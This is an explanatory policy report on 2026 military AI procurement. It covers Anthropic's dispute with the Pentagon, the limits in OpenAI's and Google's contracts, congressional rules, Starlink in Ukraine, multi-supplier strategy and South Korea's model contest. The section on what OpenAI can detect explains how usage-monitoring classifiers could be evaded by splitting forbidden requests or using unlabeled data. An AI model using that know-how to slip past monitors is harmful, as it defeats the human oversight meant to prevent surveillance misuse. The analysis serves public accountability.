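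She also reasoned that the company that replaced Anthropic would know it had to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, similarly argues that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply chain risk.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even when nobody has shown hostility or a bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with precedents and with Lin's ruling.

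The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably take the case. Morse bases this on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had sided with the executive branch, but three cases are a small sample, and full-court rehearings are rare. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business elsewhere. Appeals of both rulings could take years.

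### Whether a supplier may refuse

The government's best argument is about accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off money for a war, but neither can dismiss the head of an AI company. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief that supported the government in the D.C. Circuit. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he objects to one that becomes embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations." The objection applies whether or not Anthropic's two restrictions are wise, because another lab might have worse judgment, and a military that uses several models could face a different list of forbidden uses for each.

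Anthropic replied that it was not trying to run the military. In a statement on February 26, Amodei acknowledged that the department makes military decisions and said that the company had never objected to a particular operation. He argued that a manufacturer may decline to sell its product for a job that the product cannot safely do. A lawful use can still be beyond what the model can reliably do. The law is also a weak limit where the government interprets it in secret, as the NSA's warrantless surveillance after 2001 showed. Anthropic's argument is stronger for autonomous weapons than for surveillance, because the company knows how its model fails, whereas its objection to surveillance is largely about civil liberties, on which it has no special expertise.

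A lab knows more than the Pentagon about its model's weaknesses, and refusing to sell the model for a certain use conveys some of that knowledge. If a refusal can lead to a supply chain designation, the next lab may sign the contract and keep its doubts to itself, leaving the Pentagon less informed about what it is buying. In a brief that Lin cited, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage open debate about the technology's risks.

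The two sides are closer than their public statements suggest. Lin's ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose a different supplier, and Thayer agrees that a company can turn the government down. They disagree mainly about a supplier that the military already relies on. The Pentagon allowed itself about six months to remove Claude, so it could not have switched immediately. A contract could address much of this disagreement by requiring a long notice period and guaranteeing that existing models keep running during the transition. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another company. These terms would protect the Pentagon from a sudden loss of service without requiring it to label the supplier a threat, though they would not settle what the military may do with Claude during the transition.

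Hegseth preferred to insist on the principle, and he had another supplier. Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, under which OpenAI planned to enforce limits by running the system itself.

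## The OpenAI agreement: limits enforced by running the system

OpenAI negotiated its agreement with the Pentagon in about three days and signed it on February 27, 2026, the day Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. The agreement covers classified work, and OpenAI says it includes the two limits Anthropic had refused to drop, on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, plus a third on high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But it also lets the department use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes," the phrase Anthropic had rejected. OpenAI says it doesn't have to rely on the contract alone to enforce the limits because it runs the system itself.

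The full contract is secret, but OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reproduces a few paragraphs of it, along with language the two sides added on March 2. By then hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees had signed an open letter backing Anthropic, and some users had begun a boycott. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the original deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy," according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

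### What the published terms forbid

OpenAI describes its limits as absolute, but most of the published language forbids only what law or Pentagon policy already forbids.

| Subject | Published term | Does it add to existing rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | The model will not independently direct them where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | No |
| Other high-stakes decisions | The model will not make them where the same rules require a human to approve | No |
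| Weapons testing | Rigorous testing under Directive 3000.09, dated January 25, 2023 | Only if the Pentagon later weakens the directive |
| Private information | Compliance with named surveillance laws, and no "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans "as consistent with these authorities" | Apparently not |
| Domestic law enforcement | Only as the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of troops as police, and other laws permit | No |
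| Domestic surveillance (March 2) | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data | Yes, on a natural reading |
| Intelligence agencies (March 2) | The NSA and similar agencies need a new agreement | Yes |

The weapons clause applies only if a rule requires human control. No US law bans lethal autonomous weapons, as Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter to Hegseth. The main policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites a congressional researcher's explanation that this does not mean manual control. A person can assess the surroundings and launch a weapon that then operates alone. A Pentagon lawyer could therefore argue that the directive never "requires human control," in which case the clause would prohibit almost nothing. The deputy secretary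 can also waive the directive's review process for urgent military need.

OpenAI says that the contract refers to the rules on surveillance and weapons "as they exist today," so a later change in the law would not loosen its limits. The published text hardly supports this. It names the National Security Act of 1947 and the "FISA Act of 1978," but those years are part of the names of laws that Congress has amended many times. Executive Order 12333, which governs the intelligence agencies, appears without a date. Only Directive 3000.09 is cited with the date of a particular version, in the sentence about testing. The sentence about human control refers to "Department policy," which the department can change. An unpublished clause might freeze the other rules, but almost all the lawyers whose opinions the blogger thezvi collected in *A Tale of Three Contracts* thought OpenAI was mistaken.

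On June 5, President Trump ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how the department would reduce the risks if the new version compressed testing or limited commanders' judgment. If the date in OpenAI's contract does fix the 2023 version of the directive, that version's testing rules would still apply to OpenAI's models even if the Pentagon relaxed them for other companies' models.

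### "Intentionally" and "deliberate"

The March 2 additions are stronger. Under them, OpenAI's models "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals." They also include the department's understanding that this rules out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring," including with commercially acquired personal information. Intelligence agencies already buy such data, and AI can combine a person's location, finances and search history into a detailed profile. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, thought the new wording would go beyond current law if both sides applied it in good faith.

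In comments quoted by thezvi, Carson then imagined how a hostile Pentagon lawyer might get around it. The lawyer would say that "surveillance" has its technical meaning from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which concerns intercepting communications, so searching purchased records isn't surveillance. The lawyer would also say that "tracking" and "monitoring" imply continuing activity, so neither covers a single question about who visited a certain mosque and then booked a trip to New York. Laperruque (2026) notes in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* that the government has long used a similar argument to defend warrantless surveillance, claiming that only collecting messages counts as surveillance, not searching them afterward.

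Still, the clause mentions the "use" of purchased information. If no use of it could count as surveillance, tracking or monitoring, those words would have no effect, and courts usually avoid such readings.

"Intentionally" and "deliberate" leave a bigger gap. Agencies that collect data in bulk often expect to collect Americans' data too, but describe this as incidental. Laperruque cites US Special Operations Command, which bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1 percent of them were American, the military obtained the movements of 980,000 Americans, arguably without deliberately tracking any of them. A ban on reckless surveillance would be more likely to cover this purchase, because the buyer could foresee the result. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) suggests defining domestic surveillance to include foreseeable incidental results, or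 setting up a process that applies controls whenever such results appear.

The exclusion of the NSA is useful but incomplete. OpenAI says the department "affirmed" it but has published no contract wording for it. An NSA analyst might still work on a joint task force that has access to the system, or ask another military unit to run a search.

### What OpenAI can detect

OpenAI says it can "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed" because its models run only in the cloud, it operates and updates the software that checks their use, and OpenAI staff with security clearances help the government. It claims these arrangements give it more protection than Anthropic had. Evidence in Anthropic's lawsuit partly supports that claim, since Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts and its monitor could not block them.

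Running models only in the cloud keeps them off drones and other equipment in the field. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. This is true of a drone that must keep fighting after an enemy jams its radio link. But a model in a data center could choose targets and send the coordinates to a weapon while the connection lasts. According to thezvi, Anthropic thought the restriction made no difference because the military would use the cloud for this work anyway.

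OpenAI's main checking tools are classifiers, programs that estimate whether a request or answer falls into a forbidden category. A classifier could flag a request for a profile of a named American. It would have trouble with a table of phone locations that identifies each phone only by a number, because nothing in the request shows whose phones they are or whether a court approved the search. An analyst could also split a forbidden task into harmless-looking requests and combine the answers in other software.

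Even an accurate classifier raises many false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose the military sends 10 million requests in a month, and 100 of them break the rules. A classifier that catches 90 percent of violations and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of legitimate requests would raise 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Reviewers would have to read about 112 flagged requests for every violation they found. If the classifier blocked flagged requests automatically, it would stop about 10,000 legitimate ones, perhaps during an operation.

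Reviewers on a classified network need security clearances and permission to know about the particular program. OpenAI's cleared engineers and safety researchers could supply some of the context that a classifier lacks, but they could not freely tell uncleared colleagues what they saw. Microsoft faces the same difficulty with employees who hold foreign clearances. OpenAI describes its staff as "in the loop" but does not say they can stop a task. According to Tillipman, Altman told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions."

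These safeguards could find some violations, but OpenAI overstates them when it says they can verify that none occurred. It hasn't published which records its staff can see, or how soon. Outsiders have misjudged such arrangements before. Thezvi reported in early March that Claude Gov's classifiers could refuse requests and that Anthropic's engineers could monitor queries, but the court record later contradicted this.

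A safeguard that successfully blocks a request has one clear advantage over a promise because it removes the gain from a breach, the g in p·F ≥ g, so no punishment is needed.

If the block fails, OpenAI's stated remedy is to terminate the contract, but by then the misuse has already happened. Under ordinary federal purchasing rules, a company in a dispute must usually keep working and seek money later. The Pentagon can also use a more flexible type of agreement in which the parties write their own dispute rules, and OpenAI has not said which type it signed. Even a clear right to terminate might not work in wartime. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used government powers to keep it until a replacement was available.

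### When a safeguard blocks a lawful request

The agreement allows the Pentagon all lawful uses and gives OpenAI "full discretion" over its safeguards. Tillipman asks which provision prevails when a safeguard blocks something lawful. The Pentagon would probably say the lawful-use provision, since Hegseth told officials in a January memorandum to use models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. According to thezvi, Anthropic and the Pentagon had fought over the wording partly because both believed that an "all lawful use" clause would make it illegal to design safeguards that refused lawful requests.

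Altman seems to rely more on OpenAI's appeal as a supplier than on a legal right. He told employees he hoped the company would have the best models, so that the government would work with it "even if our safety stack annoys them." He also expected a competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. If he is right, OpenAI's safeguards depend on its lead over its rivals.

The Pentagon's position is also hard to reconcile with its case against Anthropic. Michael had warned that Anthropic might change Claude during a military operation, though Anthropic had no way to do this. But OpenAI says it can update its classifiers while the military is using its models. Officials may have trusted OpenAI more, or they may not expect its classifiers to block much.

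OpenAI's freedom to make changes may have shrunk since then. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the June 5 order directs agencies to ensure that no company can, without prior approval, "disable, degrade, or modify" an AI system that troops depend on. A stricter classifier could count as a modification. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that agencies must also end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" contrary to the policy, though they can grant waivers of up to a year.

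### Google's terms and a draft clause for civilian agencies

Google appears to have settled the same question in the government's favor. On April 27, it amended an existing contract to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose," according to Tom's Hardware. The contract includes language against domestic mass surveillance, and against autonomous weapons and target selection "without appropriate human oversight and control." But eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'*, citing The Information, reports that Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions and must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

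Google's filters may still stop careless or unauthorized users, but they are a poor check on the Pentagon, which can ask Google to change them. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, dismissed the limits as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions," according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Google told Axios that it remained committed to human oversight of weapons and opposed domestic mass surveillance.

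Google can still decline to build something. In February it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review. More than 600 employees signed a letter about its classified deal, compared with about 4,000 who had opposed Project Maven. Google went ahead with the deal, and Fortune (2026) notes that the company could point to similar terms that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted.

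Civilian agencies may get even broader rights. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchasing contracts for much of the government, has drafted a standard AI clause that would give agencies an irrevocable license for "any lawful" purpose. Under the draft, an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of its supplier's discretionary policies. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2026) thinks this would restrict filters that operate while a model runs. If so, the clause would rule out much of the control OpenAI says it has at the Pentagon. Another firm, Baker Botts, says the clause would also override a supplier's conflicting terms of service. GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* reports that GSA planned to adopt the clause in the spring of 2026 but postponed it to a later contract update after companies asked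 for more time to comment.

### Limits set by Congress

A statute could bind the Pentagon regardless of which company supplied the model. It would also tighten "any lawful use" contracts without renegotiation, because a new prohibition narrows what is lawful. OpenAI's weapons clause, which now adds little, would become stronger if Congress required human control.

Lawmakers have had trouble finding out what the contracts contain. In her letter of July 6, 2026, Warren complained that the Pentagon had disclosed little about its May 1 agreements with eight AI companies except that they allowed "lawful operational use." She asked for the full text of each agreement by July 20. She also asked whether OpenAI's terms had changed since February 28, whether the contracts allowed incidental surveillance, and whether any company had received terms that the Pentagon had not offered Anthropic. She had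 already asked for details in March. Other members of Congress may have seen the contracts, but Warren sits on the Senate Armed Services Committee, which had finished drafting new rules for military AI less than a month earlier.

Those rules are part of the annual defense policy bill for fiscal 2027. According to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), the House had passed its version by mid-October, while the Senate had only its committee's draft. Congress was still working on the bill in early December.

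The Senate draft would require autonomous weapons to let people supervise them, intervene and take manual control. The systems would have to keep records of how they selected targets, and the Pentagon would have to track failures and near misses. The draft also forbids using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but not for nuclear targeting. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the draft assigns testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut by two-thirds.

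The less detailed House version gives the Pentagon a year to revise its policy and requires procedures to identify the people responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending the use of force. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the House committee also wanted to extend the limits to mission planning and target selection, two uses that OpenAI's cloud-only rule doesn't prevent. The Senate draft doesn't address the existing power to waive the weapons directive's reviews. Under last year's defense act, the Pentagon must notify Congress within 30 days of a waiver, so lawmakers would at least learn of exceptions afterward.

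Human review can be a formality even when the law requires it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants a "five-second rule" to give people time to consider an AI system's proposed action. Five seconds may be too short to help. Laperruque cites Israeli personnel who spent less than a minute on each target generated by a system called Lavender, and who saw themselves as little more than a stamp of approval.

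The Senate draft's supplier terms mostly address the kind of dependence that the F-35 program created. Contractors would have to justify restrictions on technical data, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary. The draft also favors competition among several AI suppliers and bars them from training commercial products on the department's information, according to Traders Union's *Senate NDAA markup adds Warren-backed housing and contractor transparency measures*. These provisions do not determine whether a lab may insist on usage restrictions.

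The Arms Control Association says the draft's protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in other Democratic senators' proposals. Unless the final bill goes further, the clearest limit on using AI to analyze purchased data about Americans may remain a sentence in OpenAI's contract. That contract does not bind the Pentagon when it uses another company's model.

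## One supplier or several: Starlink, the Pentagon's eight AI companies and South Korea's contest

The limits OpenAI sets matter less if the Pentagon can give the same work to Google. A buyer with only one supplier doesn't have that option, as Ukraine found with Starlink, the satellite internet service that Elon Musk's SpaceX operates. The Pentagon has tried to avoid depending on one AI supplier by signing up eight companies, while South Korea has used a contest to develop suppliers of its own.

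### Starlink in Ukraine

On the day Russia invaded Ukraine, February 24, 2022, a cyberattack disrupted a satellite operator that Ukraine used, and Starlink soon filled the gap. SpaceX supplied the first terminals, and donors such as Poland, the United States and Germany sent more. Ukrainian troops came to depend on the service to fly drones and aim artillery.

In late September 2022, Ukraine was trying to recapture the Kherson region. According to a Reuters investigation, reprinted in the Daily Asian Age as *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025), Musk told a senior engineer to cut Starlink coverage there, and staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Drones lost their connection, and a Ukrainian military official said an attempt to encircle Russian troops in the town of Beryslav failed as a result. Ukraine later took the town.

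SpaceX called the report inaccurate but didn't identify any errors, and Musk had written a few months earlier that the company would never do such a thing. The outage is well supported, because people near the front experienced it and some news outlets reported it at the time. The claim that Musk ordered it rests on the accounts of three unnamed people. They believed he feared that Ukrainian advances would provoke a Russian nuclear attack, a worry that some senior US officials shared. Reuters could not establish exactly when he gave the order or how long the outage lasted.

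People often confuse this episode with a dispute over Crimea in the same month. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson wrote that Musk had switched off coverage there to stop an attack on Russian ships. Musk replied that Crimea had never had coverage and that he had refused a request to provide it. Isaacson conceded that his account was flawed. Nobody disputes that SpaceX limited some military uses. Its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said in February 2023 that the company had never intended Ukraine to use Starlink offensively and had taken steps to prevent it.

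Ukraine could neither see what SpaceX was doing nor punish it. When the terminals stopped working, Ukrainian troops could not tell whether the cause was a fault, sabotage or a decision by SpaceX. Ukrainian officials called the Pentagon, which had few explanations. Even if Ukraine had known the cause, it would have had no comparable network to switch to.

In June 2023, the Pentagon confirmed that it had contracted with SpaceX for Starlink service in Ukraine but kept the terms secret. Isaacson writes that SpaceX also began selling the US military a separate service, Starshield, and let the government decide how to use it. Such a contract gives the customer the right to decide where the service works, but SpaceX still runs the satellites, so the customer also needs some way to make the company comply.

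### The quarrel of June 2025

In June 2025, a public dispute between Musk and President Trump gave the US government reason to ask how much power it had over SpaceX. Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies, and Musk answered that SpaceX would start to decommission Dragon, the spacecraft that takes American astronauts to the International Space Station. Musk soon withdrew the threat, but NASA's lawyers had already considered whether it might count as notice that SpaceX was ending its contract.

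The White House then told the Pentagon and NASA to collect details of their SpaceX contracts, according to a Reuters report carried by GDN Online. Its four sources said this was to prepare for possible retaliation. About $22 billion in contracts was at stake. *Trump officials reviewed SpaceX contracts, found most too critical to cut* (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that on June 9 an official at the General Services Administration asked agencies for "scorecards" showing each contract's value and whether a competitor could do the work. Officials concluded that the Pentagon and NASA could not do without most of the contracts.

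The threats were public, but the purpose of the review is disputed. According to Benzinga, a White House official said the review also covered other large contractors. The government has not published the scorecards, so outsiders can't check which contracts officials thought they could cancel.

Trump's and Musk's threats were both weak. Trump would have seriously harmed the government by carrying out his, and Musk would have lost SpaceX one of its largest customers. Lori Garver, a former deputy head of NASA, told Reuters that the government needed contractual assurances that Musk would not cut off its services. Such assurances would help the government win damages in court, but it would still be without the spacecraft in the meantime.

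### The agreements of May 1, 2026

In July 2025, the Pentagon had agreements with four AI labs, but it came to depend on Anthropic's Claude for its most sensitive work. It had approved the other labs as suppliers but had not made their models ready for the classified systems that used Claude. After the break with Anthropic, it began preparing them.

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to put AI on its classified networks: SpaceX (which now includes xAI, the developer of the Grok models), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. It added Oracle hours later. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, said it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner," according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Some of the companies were still negotiating their contracts,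 and the Pentagon did not disclose what it would pay or when the models would arrive.

Michael had a second argument for diversity that didn't depend on the dispute. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes him asking what would have happened if the department's only model had fallen behind its competitors. With several models, the Pentagon can also give each the same task and compare the answers. This reveals some of the information that a sole supplier could hide, but not a weakness that all the models share.

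### How independent the eight are

Of the eight companies, only OpenAI, Google and SpaceX offer the Pentagon a leading proprietary model as an alternative to Claude. Nvidia and the startup Reflection develop open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle mainly supply computing.

Many of the eight companies also depend on one another. Nvidia has invested in Reflection and sells chips to most of the others. OpenAI rents computing power from Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, and Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI after a restructuring in October 2025. Google has owned a small part of SpaceX since 2015. Google is probably the most self-sufficient of the group because it designs its own AI chips and runs its own cloud.

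These connections reduce the protection from a second supplier. Suppose two models are each unavailable 5 percent of the time. If the causes are unrelated, both will be down only 0.25 percent of the time. But if both models run in the same data center, and its failures account for 4 of those 5 percentage points, both will be down about 4 percent of the time.

Shared ownership is a separate concern, because a shareholder in two suppliers has less reason to want them to undercut each other. The known shareholdings are too small to show that this is happening, and Google and OpenAI clearly compete hard for other customers.

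SpaceX is in an unusual position because the Pentagon could replace Grok with another model fairly easily but has no equal substitute for the company's rockets and satellites. In another dispute, SpaceX could use the Pentagon's dependence on its launches to resist pressure over AI. Or the government could threaten the AI contract because it relies too heavily on the launches to threaten those.

The Pentagon may also be replacing dependence on a model with dependence on the software used to access it. Military users reach many of the models through Palantir's Maven Smart System, which sorts and analyzes intelligence. The Pentagon's AI chief says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). Palantir lets users choose among models, so an AI lab is easy to drop from Maven. But the data stays with Palantir and users are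 accustomed to its software, which could make Palantir hard to replace.

### What it took to replace Claude

The removal of Claude is the best evidence so far of how hard it is to switch suppliers. In March 2026, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic tools that the military was using in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). By September 10, Michael said the transition was about 90 percent complete and that the Maven work had moved months earlier.

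The BBC reported on October 5 that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. According to a summary of the BBC's report in the Korean outlet iNews24, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), the Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August but was late because Claude was built into several systems. The phase-out took about seven months.

*Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said the change had no operational impact. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster. Both men have an interest in saying so, because Sankar's company sells the ability to switch models and Michael led the break with Anthropic. Neither gave figures for the cost or for how the new models performed on the tasks Claude had done.

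Adding a supplier is slow even when nobody objects. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, opened in December 2025 with only Google's Gemini. In June 2026, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to join in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). ChatGPT and Grok joined on August 31, after months of security testing. An official said the department wanted a design that "prevents AI vendor lock" (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

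Seven months is very short by the standards of the F-35 but long during a war, and the Pentagon kept using Claude for most of that time. A supplier that stopped work could have done serious damage. Anthropic did not stop, and it could not have shut off the models already running on the Pentagon's systems, whereas SpaceX could cut off Starlink within hours.

### South Korea's contest

The Pentagon could choose among existing companies, but South Korea wanted domestic suppliers that could compete with American and Chinese labs. In June 2025 it launched a contest to build a national foundation model, a general-purpose model that other companies and agencies can adapt. The target was at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models.

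Fifteen groups applied to South Korea's contest to develop a national AI foundation model. The science ministry shortlisted ten and in August 2025 chose five, led by Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, NC AI, LG AI Research and Upstage. Nam (2025) reported in *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* that the state gave them access to chips and other support, and planned to name the winners "K-AI" companies. The state would then eliminate the weakest in successive rounds.

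The ministry had planned to drop one team in the first round, in January 2026, but dropped two. NC AI's scores were too low. Naver Cloud failed a rule on "sovereignty" because its encoder, the component that converts images into a form the model can process, used weights from Alibaba's Qwen, a Chinese model, according to Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026). The ministry then offered the empty place to new applicants. Naver, NC AI and the internet company Kakao declined to apply, and The Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026) reports that many in the industry thought the benefits did not justify the risks of trying again. Only two groups applied, and the ministry picked the one led by the startup Motif Technologies.

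The second round ended in August. iNews24 published the ministry's explanation of the scoring in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억* (안, 2026).

| Part of the score | Maximum | Average of the four teams | Gap between first and fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 22.5 | 4 |
| Expert reviewers | 35 | 28.8 | 2.4 |
| Users | 25 | 17.6 | 5 |

Motif came last overall, although its model scored highest on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent set of benchmarks. It scored 47, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). The index counted for 25 of the 40 benchmark points. If the ministry converted index scores to points proportionally, Motif's lead of 16 over LG was worth only 4 points, which a poor score from users could have offset.

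The ministry said Motif's model was less usable than the others. It had also asked Artificial Analysis, which found no evidence of systematic memorization, whether any team had tuned its model to the benchmarks. Giving 60 points to human judgment makes sense for a buyer that wants a useful product, because companies can train for a known benchmark. But the ministry would not publish the teams' scores on each part, so Motif could not check why it had lost. Motif filed an objection, but only LG, SK Telecom and Upstage remained in October.

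Each of the three competitors in South Korea's contest is getting the use of chips worth about 40 billion won ($30 million) over six months. Two finalists are due to be chosen in February 2027, according to *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026).

By then, however, the government may care more about another program. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said in August that the contest's evaluation system lagged behind global standards, and the ministry began to review the whole design. In October it announced a separate effort to build a frontier model, which will start in March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of state investment. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that 3.9 trillion won of this will buy 10,000 Nvidia chips and that companies must match the state's money.

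Bae says the two programs serve different needs, because many industries want cheap, specialized models. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, doubts that anyone will choose the national foundation model once a better Korean one exists. The government is still deciding what support the finalists will get. Companies that devoted staff and money to winning the first contest may therefore find that winning is worth less than they expected, which could make them more cautious about the next one. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences described the same problem for a regulator that cannot commit to future terms.

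The contest has still given the state some power, because the state can compare the teams every few months and drop one without ending the project. But the contest has reduced the number of companies willing to take part, and the plan for independence from foreign labs relies on chips from a single American company.

France has taken a simpler approach by backing its leading AI developer, Mistral, as a national champion. In January 2026, the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that gives the military and related bodies access to Mistral's models on French-controlled infrastructure. France avoids paying for several teams and can share its secrets with only one company. But if it became unhappy with Mistral, the strongest alternatives would be foreign, and switching to one would defeat the purpose of backing a national champion. This presumably gives Mistral leverage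 in negotiations. Because the models run on French-controlled infrastructure, existing systems could at least keep working after a dispute.

### What a second supplier is worth

Suppose a ministry buys a model from one lab, and a rival would do a year's work for $50 million. If the ministry hasn't prepared to switch, switching would cost another $40 million, so the current lab can charge up to $90 million. Now suppose the ministry spends $15 million a year to keep the rival ready, with security clearances, working connections and a small share of the work. Switching would then cost only $10 million, so the current lab could charge at most $60 million. The ministry would save up to $30 million on the current lab's price, or up to $15 million after paying to keep the rival ready.

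The ministry must also share its secrets with a second company. If each company has a 2 percent chance per year of a leak that would do $500 million of damage, the second adds about $10 million in expected losses, which still leaves the ministry $5 million ahead. If a leak would do $1 billion of damage, the ministry is $5 million behind. The risk of such leaks is one reason some people want a single Western project for the most dangerous AI. A third supplier would cost as much as the second but lower the price much less, because the current lab already faces a prepared competitor.

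A second supplier also makes the threat of punishment more believable. In the first section's example, a lab stood to gain $40 million by breaking a promise but faced an expected penalty of only $10 million, because it put the chance of a government ban at one in five. If a ready replacement raises that chance to four in five in the lab's estimate, the expected penalty rises to $40 million, which is just enough to deter the lab.

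### Rivals and restrictions

A government can use the same threat to make a lab give up its usage restrictions. Suppose each rival that can do the work has a 30 percent chance of accepting whatever terms the government wants. If the lab has one rival, the government has a 30 percent chance of finding a replacement. With three rivals, that chance rises to about 66 percent (1 − 0.7³), and with seven, to about 92 percent. This assumes that the labs decide independently. Extra rivals would help the government less if they all objected for the same reasons. But competitors that openly agreed to refuse together might break antitrust law.

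In February 2026, the Pentagon was pressing four labs to let it use their AI for "all lawful purposes," according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Anthropic refused, but OpenAI accepted the phrase. On May 1, the Pentagon said it would deploy AI from seven companies for "lawful operational use," as Martin (2026) reported in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*. Oracle joined later, bringing the number to eight. Anthropic's refusal set the Pentagon back months of work but did not prevent it from obtaining AI on the terms it wanted.

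Labs also compete for users and researchers, which can give them a reason to restrict how the government uses their models. OpenAI added its clause on domestic surveillance after customers and employees objected to the original deal. This pressure depends on people knowing what a lab has agreed to, and the Pentagon has not published the May agreements.

A government could also use competition to get stricter safeguards. It could, for example, require every supplier to accept outside testing and replace any that refused. South Korea enforced its sovereignty rule in much this way when it eliminated Naver, one of the country's largest internet companies, and continued with the other teams.

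## Claude Mythos and the June 2026 order: agencies that want different things

A lab that deals with several government agencies can play them off against one another, just as a government can with several suppliers. In April 2026, while the Pentagon was arguing in court that Anthropic endangered national security, other agencies were asking the company for its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos is unusually good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them, so network defenders would like to use it before attackers have something similar. Anthropic thought it too dangerous for general release and gave it to about 40 organizations, only 12 of which it named, according to Axios.

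### Agencies that banned Claude and then wanted Mythos

On February 27, President Trump ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and most obeyed within about a week, according to records cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Judge Rita Lin suspended the order on March 26, which let civilian agencies deal with the company again. Anthropic announced Mythos on April 7, after briefing senior officials at several agencies.

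| Agency | February and March 2026 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | Declared Anthropic a supply chain risk | Kept removing Claude and fighting Anthropic in court |
| National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon | Came under the Pentagon's ban | Reportedly using Mythos by April 19 |
| White House | Trump ordered all agencies to stop using Claude | Chief of staff Susie Wiles met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on April 17 |
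| Office of Management and Budget (OMB) | No separate action known | Emailed departments about Mythos on April 14 |
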